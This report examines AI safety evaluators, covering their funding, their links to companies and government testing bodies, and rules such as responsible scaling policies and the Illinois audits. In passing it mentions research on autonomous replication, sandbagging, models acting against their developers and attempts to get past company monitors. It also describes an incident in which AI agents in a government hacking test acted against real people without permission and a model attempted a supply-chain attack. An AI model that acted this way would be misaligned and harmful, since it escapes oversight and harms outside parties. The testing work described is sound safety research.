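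The 80% support in the last row is so high mostly because it leaves out the undecided. In Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), every respondent counted in the result said Governor Gavin Newsom should either sign the bill or reject it. In AIPI's July poll, 52% of Californians wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Among those who gave a preference, 79% wanted him to sign.

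The poll with Ball also shows that support shrank as voters heard more. The bill led by 37 points on the first question. After voters heard fuller arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents, a lead of 26 points. When the poll named well-known people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the lead fell to 15 points. Voters would hear all of this in a real campaign, so their first reaction to a neutral summary probably overstates the support a bill would keep.

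Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The polls may still have had an effect, but it is hard to find a decision that they changed. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to one in May, before AIPI's first poll on it, and legislators weakened the bill in August against the preferences that AIPI reported. Lawmakers did cite polling in their arguments. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was carrying a different AI bill, told KQED that the subject was "polling at astronomical rates", but did not say whose polls she meant.

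### AIPI in 2026

AIPI still polls on proposals while officials are considering them. In June 2026 some White House officials were weighing an executive order to create a formal safety review for advanced models. AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters whether such a review should be required or voluntary; 65% chose required and 22% chose voluntary. Majorities of both parties preferred a requirement, as did 74% of voters over 65 but only half of those under 35.

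Several questions in this poll gave arguments from both sides, as the SB 1047 polls had. The order may still have helped AIPI's position, because respondents read that advanced models might help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before they chose between required and voluntary review. Support for similar ideas also varied by ten points within the poll, from 59% for government safety testing to 69% for focusing more on safety review than on helping companies innovate.

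AIPI publishes its questions and results in full, so critics can check such things. Other pollsters who have asked similar questions have usually found the same side ahead. AIPI's press releases are less reliable than its data because they present weak answers as beliefs and reactions to a short description as a mandate. A policymaker who uses the polls should read the toplines first, but even these don't include the questions AIPI chose not to ask, such as whether voters trust the government to regulate AI.

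In 2023 AIPI described itself as a think tank founded to advocate oversight of AI. On its website it now describes itself as "an independent research organization", and Daniel Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, which does advocacy and lobbying. The division follows American tax law, under which AIPI, as a charity, can take tax-deductible donations but may do only limited lobbying, while the network is a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely.

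AIPI and the network share staff. Colson founded and directs both. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, is AIPI's president and also directs the network's work with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. Peter Wildeford, who criticized the limits on the Hugging Face investigation as the network's head of policy, has the same title at AIPI. The person who sends someone an AIPI poll may therefore also contact them about a bill.

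Polling has also become a smaller part of the work. In a 2026 funding appeal, the AI Policy Institute set a base budget of $3.87 million for the year, up from the $1.12 million it spent in 2025. About a quarter of the budget was for polling, research and events together, and more than half was for core staff. The institute's first stated goal is to educate federal lawmakers about advanced AI and extreme risks.

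In the appeal, AIPI said that more than 30 members of Congress had publicly discussed highly advanced AI or loss of control without dismissing the subject, and it claimed substantial credit for much of this change. It also said that senior policymakers in both parties had received its polling well. But it singled out Beall's testimony to Congress, in which he explained the risks himself, as the turning point.

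## How evaluators came to work with governments and companies

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, whereas a polling group can survey voters without anyone's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had given ARC Evals access to their models by March 2023, before either company had promised a government that it would allow outside testing. Governments began asking for such tests that summer, when few people knew how to run them.

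### A promise with no named tester

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies would test their systems before release and that this testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts".

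The full text of the companies' commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists what the tests should cover, including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies agreed to draw on "independent domain experts" for every major release of a model more powerful overall than any already available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

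Neither document named an evaluator. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) pointed out the same day that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and the White House again named no evaluator. The words "in part" set no minimum, so a company could have kept its promise by hiring a few consultants for a few days.

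ARC Evals published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude for autonomous replication four months before the July commitments, which include a line about models copying themselves. The White House documents don't mention ARC Evals. ARC Evals cited the line in September to show that companies had agreed to test for this ability, but did not claim to have suggested the wording. The commitments show that governments wanted this kind of test, but not that ARC Evals persuaded them.

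### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

The British government named its testers. Its Frontier AI Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, the department had only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

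In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". It wanted to build a government research team to do this. But the UK was hosting the first AI Safety Summit eight weeks later, too soon for a new team to develop everything itself.

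The Taskforce therefore announced partnerships with outside organizations, including ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and the security consultancy Trail of Bits. It also planned to work with Redwood Research and RAND. The Taskforce introduced ARC Evals by describing the organization's earlier tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the access those companies had granted probably helped ARC Evals gain a government partner. The Taskforce and ARC Evals would assess risks "just beyond the frontier" together before the summit.

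In its second report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research and OpenMined as partners, bringing the total to 11. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds tools for controlled access to data and models. Apollo, which had announced itself only five months earlier, was helping the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems.

According to the second report, the Taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Industry salaries had risen sharply, and the best-known AI organizations also offered prestige and a chance to learn. Partnerships gave officials help from people they could not easily hire. Neither report says whether the Taskforce paid its partners.

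The Taskforce also competed with some of these partners for staff. By September its team included researchers who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board with the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. ARC Evals was then still part of his organization, so the same report announced him as an adviser and his testing team as a partner. The report said that appointments would comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but did not discuss this overlap. It does not show that Christiano had any say in the choice of ARC Evals. Because there were so few specialists, many of the people who could advise a government on evaluators were likely to be evaluators themselves or to work with them.

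### Rules that depend on tests

A test result is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. ARC Evals, now METR, had been discussing this problem with several parties, and it published its answer, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. These policies, now more often called frontier safety policies, tie a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. The post credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

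ARC Evals wanted each policy to answer five questions:

- Which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue?
- Which safeguards does each dangerous ability require?
- How will the developer catch early warning signs?
- Will the developer pause if it can't improve its safeguards in time?
- How can outsiders check that it is keeping its word?

One of the post's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through building a biological weapon. The developer would first have to test for this ability. If the model had it, the developer would have to prevent users from getting such help and secure the weights well enough to prevent theft. If it couldn't control how the model was used, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If its security was too weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing more models with that ability until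 security improved.

ARC Evals thought such policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue otherwise. This compromise only works if the tests are accurate, and ARC Evals acknowledged that researchers might not be able to build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

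Another difficulty was that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. ARC Evals therefore suggested letting a developer continue past its own limits if it thought competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This exception makes a policy easier for a company to adopt, but it also lets the company relax its limits when competition is most intense.

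ARC Evals wrote in a post that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and hoped they would serve as practice for standards, outside audits and regulation. A month later, it edited the post to say more clearly that the policies were no substitute for regulation, because some readers had worried that people would treat them as one.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker. Level 3 would require much stricter security, and Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model if expert testers found any meaningful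 risk of catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its policy. The origin of the idea is unusually easy to establish because the group that proposed it and the first company to adopt it give the same account.

The British government took up the idea quickly. Before the summit it asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October 2023 it offered them a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six of the guide's nine recommended processes came from commitments companies had made that July. The first process in the guide, "responsible capability scaling", was not one of those six. It had the main features of ARC Evals' proposal: risk thresholds set in advance, safeguards tied to each threshold, preparations to pause, and outside verification. ARC Evals' post linked to a speech on responsible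 scaling by Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge of DSIT.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 that had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

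The policies created demand for tests, because a company that promises to act when its model reaches a certain level of ability has to find out whether the model has reached it. Nine of the 12 policies set such levels, and nine set out when or how often the company would run tests. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities.

The companies' policies created less demand for outside testers. METR found some form of accountability in all 12 policies, but this can mean oversight by the company's own board or by outsiders. A company can keep most of its promises using only its own staff.

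The promises are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 companies' policies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026.

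Legislators have since made parts of the idea compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

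### The government builds its own laboratory

At the November 2023 summit, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The British government also made the Taskforce permanent as AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), the institute had recruited 23 technical researchers and begun testing unreleased models by the following February. Its network of partners had also doubled to more than 20, so the new staff did not immediately replace outside help.

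In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth described government safety testing as the institute's first "product". The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026, the institute published results on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

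The AI Security Institute (AISI) described what a government can add to AI evaluation in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. State testers can use sensitive information about weapons and attackers that a nonprofit would not normally see. AISI said it concentrated on areas where government had special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work.

The later work listed on the AI Security Institute's blog overlaps considerably with that of the specialists:

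| Subject | Specialist known for it | AISI's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | METR | RepliBench, a set of replication tests, 2025 |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | METR | A similar trend for hacking tasks, 2026 |
| Deliberate underperformance | Apollo Research | An exercise comparing ten ways to detect it, 2025 |
| Models that act against their developers | Apollo Research | Tests of three Claude models, 2025 |
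| Monitoring inside AI companies | METR | Attempts to get past companies' monitors, 2026 |
| Trends across many models | Epoch AI | Frontier AI Trends Report, 2025 |

AISI competes with these groups for scarce researchers and for access to unreleased models in the short time before launch, but not for paying customers, because it doesn't sell its tests. It has some advantages in getting access, because companies promised it to governments at the summit and may want good relations with a state. But METR and Apollo were still testing new models in 2026, so AISI has not displaced them.

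Duplicate testing has some value, because if two teams test a model independently and reach the same result, a mistake by one of them is less likely to explain it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also makes testing cheaper for everyone else. It has given away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, since 2024, and in June 2026 it published an engineering guide that it says other organizations can use to build their own version of AISI.

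A state laboratory cannot replace public evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. So British officials may learn a great deal that foreign governments, legislators and the public do not. AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, and describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

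Government testers can cause accidents, too. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI was explaining its own failure, much as AI companies do when they assess their own work.

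### Governments as customers

Governments have continued to pay outsiders while building their own teams. METR lists AISI among its funders and partners. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has also worked for AISI and the AI Office.

Eighteen organizations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, competed for a British government contract for research and tests on hacking and autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) announced the £5 million award, twice the initial estimate, in July 2025. Quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%. The winner was Rethink Priorities UK, which shares its name with the think tank that first sponsored Epoch AI and Apollo. The notice names no subcontractors, so it does not show whether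 any of the specialists did part of the work.

The European Commission needed help because its AI Office has to assess the risks of general-purpose models across the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of them covering one kind of risk each. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety researchers to apply, lists budgets of €1.8 million for the part on weapons of mass destruction, €2 million for hacking and €1.8 million for loss of control.

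The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the part on weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work in which the group will model how an attack might happen, develop tests, run them on frontier models and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI's partners are SaferAI and SecureBio. SecureBio specializes in biological threats and already had a contract from the American government's testing center (SecureBio, 2026). One subcontractor is a company that builds evaluations, and another, GovAI (the generalist group that grew out of FHI), will model threats.

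Commercial firms also took part in the tender. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced in *AI safety project work for the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) that it would work on the part about wider effects on society.

Governments have become both customers and competitors of evaluators, sometimes through the same institute. AISI, for example, funds METR and studies several of the same subjects. This arrangement probably benefits METR on balance for now, because it gains a funder that isn't an AI company. It could become less comfortable if AISI had to choose between paying METR and hiring more staff to do similar work.

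### Who will audit the developers

Companies have mostly been free to choose whether to take part in these tests, but Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, places its main duties on these developers, using the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, for conflicts of interest and for publishing the report. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

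The auditor will have to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that this includes checking whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The post compares the arrangement to outside assurance in finance and data privacy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from disclosure to verification and compares the Illinois audits with those the EU requires of large online platforms.

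This kind of audit differs from the work METR and Apollo are known for, which is testing what a model can do or tends to do. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company did what it said it would, which involves reading records, interviewing staff and examining procedures. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass, even if its models were dangerous. If the framework is vague, the auditor can't easily decide whether the company has complied.

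That favors commercial auditors, who already check compliance and can send large teams to the same client every year. The method of payment also favors them. A developer must retain its own auditor and will presumably pay the fee, but METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. To take on such audits, METR would have to start charging developers, find a donor to cover the cost, or work through an arrangement in which developers didn't pay it directly.

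Apollo could accept a fee more easily now that it is a for-profit company. But if a developer bought Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, Apollo would have a commercial interest in a client whose internal controls it had to judge. Large accounting and consulting firms could face the same problem if they sold other services to the developers they audited.

Commercial firms may still need the specialists to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough to reveal a dangerous ability, because checking financial controls does not teach an auditor to do that. Under the EU contracts, a lead organization brings in smaller groups for particular kinds of risk. An accounting firm could similarly manage an Illinois audit and hire a specialist to examine the evaluations.

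The law also gives developers a milder reason to use outside evaluators before release. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), when a large developer launches a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer may report that none were, but it must do so publicly. METR and Apollo can do this work without becoming auditors, and it is much closer than auditing to what they already do.

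## Money, access and personal ties: testing the claims to neutrality

The auditors that Illinois requires will have to meet conflict-of-interest rules set by law, while METR, Apollo and Epoch AI follow rules they wrote themselves. People who call such groups neutral or independent can mean that they take no position on policy, that they refuse money from the companies they measure, that they control what they publish, or that they have no stake in the result, whether through shares, personal ties or loyalty to a cause.

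An organization can meet one of these standards and fail another. Epoch AI takes no side on policy but has worked for four of the AI companies whose models it compares. METR has not accepted money from AI companies but has helped them write their safety policies.

### Positions on policy

Only Epoch AI claims to have no position. It states on its website that it does not lobby and is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world. Its staff disagree about that question. It takes on projects that could speed up or slow down AI development, provided their main purpose is to help the public understand the technology.

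Epoch AI's publications mostly support this claim, but choosing what to measure can still favor one side. The organization acknowledges having an "opinionated view" of which questions matter most. Its forecast that a fixed compute threshold could cover hundreds of models by 2030 contains no recommendation, but it is probably more useful to people who want to raise the threshold than to those who want to keep it.

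METR does not claim to be neutral about the danger. It describes its mission as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it has sent the US government suggestions on reporting rules, safety guidance and the 2025 AI Action Plan. METR (2025) reported that it was still helping AI companies develop their frontier safety policies. It also publishes comparisons of these policies and has judged whether Anthropic's models crossed a threshold that Anthropic set. An adviser that helped shape rules may be slow to conclude that they are badly designed, even if it applies them strictly.

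Apollo wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe and promises policy proposals based on its research. Palisade and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) openly press for tighter control of AI. Four of the five organizations therefore have views on what should happen, so their claims to independence must be based on money, editorial control and personal ties.

### Who pays

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed accounts of its funding. Its main donor is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025:

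| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | General support |
| 2023 | $7.11 million | General support, in two grants |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | General support |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | General support, plus $70,000 to improve the FrontierMath benchmark |
| 2026 | $26.07 million | $22.73 million in general support in October, $2.74 million for tracking data centers and $600,000 for computing |

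Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant was larger than everything it had given Epoch AI before 2026. Its grants to Epoch AI add up to $47.8 million. The other donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the total. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000, but these are unlikely to change that share much.

Epoch AI also works for AI companies. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and worked with OpenAI on FrontierMath since 2024. It does not publish what each company paid, so outsiders can't tell how much income it would lose if one of them left.

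Epoch AI holds part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It explains that these shares would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This makes sense as insurance, because the shares should rise if AI grows quickly and more people need the data. It also gives Epoch AI a small financial interest in the industry whose growth it forecasts, though a single report is unlikely to noticeably change the value of a diversified portfolio.

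METR has raised more money and has stricter rules about where it comes from. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

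METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs, including through a charitable fund. As worded, the rule does not cover former employees or foundations that own shares in an AI company.

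AI companies give METR free use of their models, which they normally sell by the token. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the blogger SE Gyges objects that these tokens are worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash while accepting them does not make METR independent. METR needs to use a model to test it, but it also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. METR could answer much of the objection by paying for the tokens it uses in that work.

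Apollo Research thinks companies should pay for evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should become an established industry and says it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

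These rules make it harder for a company to buy a particular result, but a company that dislikes a result can still hire a different evaluator next time. This matters more when an evaluator has fewer customers, and OpenAI made most of the models on Apollo's list of assessments.

The consultancy Accenture has a closer commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared industry fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should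 not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that Accenture hardly meets.

Palisade and AIPI both ask donors for money. AIPI's planned budget for 2026 was more than three times what it spent in 2025. Donors who respond to an appeal about the dangers of AI probably expect the research to confirm those dangers, so taking no company money does not remove every financial pressure.

### The FrontierMath contract

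The best-documented conflict of interest at any of the five organizations concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to pay for it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

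Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not receive it in time. The announcement and the first versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI, and many readers assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced in a broadcast that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI had added a mention of OpenAI to the paper a few hours earlier, but still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions.

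Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this either. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Epoch AI disclosed an AI company's sponsorship only to contributors who asked, although the contract allowed it to tell the others.

In January 2025, contributors to the FrontierMath benchmark and other researchers objected. Some thought that mathematicians who wanted to help the public monitor AI had unknowingly helped OpenAI improve it. Others doubted the o3 score because Epoch AI had only OpenAI's verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Even without training on a benchmark, a company can use it to test many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3,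 but outsiders could not check this.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, accepted that the organization should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Its lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test of the model.

For that test, Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own the problems and see the questions but would not receive the solutions. If a model performs much better on the other problems than on the holdout, it has probably benefited from OpenAI's access to the answers.

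A holdout this small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model could solve 25% of new problems of this kind, its score on 50 of them would vary by chance, falling between about 13% and 37% in 95% of tests. A holdout score of 20% would therefore not show whether OpenAI's 25% was inflated.

Epoch AI first promised to tell future contributors about industry money and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025 Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing them or by offering them to any company for a fee. He acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. The new rules did not undo the old contract, and OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the harder set of problems Epoch AI was then preparing.

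Epoch AI still works with OpenAI on FrontierMath, and this time it discloses the arrangement on its website. In 2026 the site lists an audit of the benchmark's data and a program for checking answers to open problems, alongside a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for improving the same benchmark.

Nothing in the case shows that Epoch AI published a false score, and the 25% score was OpenAI's own figure. The contract let Epoch AI publish its results freely, but readers did not learn who had paid for the test until six weeks later, and they learned who had the answers later still.

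### Control over publication

Before accepting a project, Epoch AI now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, though some of its government work stays confidential.

METR gained more control over publication during 2026. Anthropic could still have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under terms Anthropic announced the same month, six METR evaluators work inside the company and can publish their conclusions without its approval. Anthropic can still redact the evidence behind those conclusions, as it did in November.

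METR also keeps some information about itself private. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization. These levels cover companies' secrets and also METR's own relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. An outsider checking METR for conflicts of interest therefore depends on what METR chooses to disclose.

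Apollo starts every new project at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to make a case for lowering it. It does this because research on dangerous behavior could help people who want to cause harm. Apollo also refuses any work that would lead it to misrepresent its findings. However, when a result goes unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell whether publishing it would have been dangerous or would only have embarrassed a client.

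The possibility of losing future access can influence an evaluator less visibly than a veto. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they cause trouble. Editing rules don't prevent this influence, because an evaluator can soften a report without being asked. Palisade and AIPI are much less exposed to it, because Palisade mostly tests models that any customer can use and AIPI needs only voters who are willing to answer questions.

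### Spouses, friends and former employers

METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

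Some of the ties involve senior people. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, in some of its early work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who ran the organization that METR grew out of and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

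METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator's spouse was not yet helping to oversee the company during the investigation. The investigator would still have a clear conflict of interest in any future investigation of OpenAI.

AI companies and safety officials defend the general pattern, telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well qualified to test frontier models. This explains why evaluators hire from the companies, but evaluators still need to disclose these ties. Under its own policy, METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is demanding, but staff have to guess the outsider's reaction.

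The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has also published a shared standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which METR staff helped write. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several gaps in it. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation is employed by the company or a direct competitor at the same time, but not recent jobs, finished consulting work or job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

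Bak-Coleman found examples in METR's work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. In the November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct, and METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the document. The standard did not require METR to remove the evaluator.

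Discussing a job with an AI company seems a more serious problem than having worked there. A former employee may have old loyalties but also knows where to look for problems, while someone hoping for an offer has a direct reason to avoid offending the company. METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers, and the companies can pay much more, so such job discussions will probably happen again.

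AEF-1 also allows a competitor to own part of an evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

Epoch AI's former staff have gone in opposite directions. Hobbhahn founded Apollo, but in 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for training AI to automate people's work. Sevilla wrote that starting companies is not Epoch AI's purpose, but that he was glad to employ people with different beliefs about AI until their paths no longer fit its mission. Epoch AI may negotiate a deal at a fair price with former staff who want to make money from work they did there.

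A co-founder of Epoch AI and three colleagues left for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Their departure is evidence that Epoch AI's staff disagree about AI progress, since an organization that hired only people who wanted to slow AI down would be unlikely to lose staff to such a company. Donors who supported Epoch AI because they feared AI may be unhappy that their money helped train people who now help build it.

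### Two accusations

METR in particular has some critics who think the AI companies have captured it and others who call it a front for the safety community, the network of researchers, funders and organizations that work on catastrophic AI risk. Many members of that network come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

Gyges makes the strongest version of the case for capture. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR has no legal power over Anthropic and can enter only by invitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its supervisor away. On this view, the arrangement makes Anthropic look supervised and weakens the case for real regulation.

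Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines funding and staffing ties rather than individual motives. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on charities funded by oil investors. He expects the reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable funds and some former employees have sold theirs, but thinks the public may still reasonably withhold trust.

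The commentator Kevin Bass combines the two accusations. In a post on X, Bass (2026) wrote that Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, had put Anthropic stock into his foundation, and that the stock's value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argues that METR therefore has too much to lose if Anthropic fails. He adds that the same donors also pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for evaluators such as METR, and that the whole network grows as Anthropic does.

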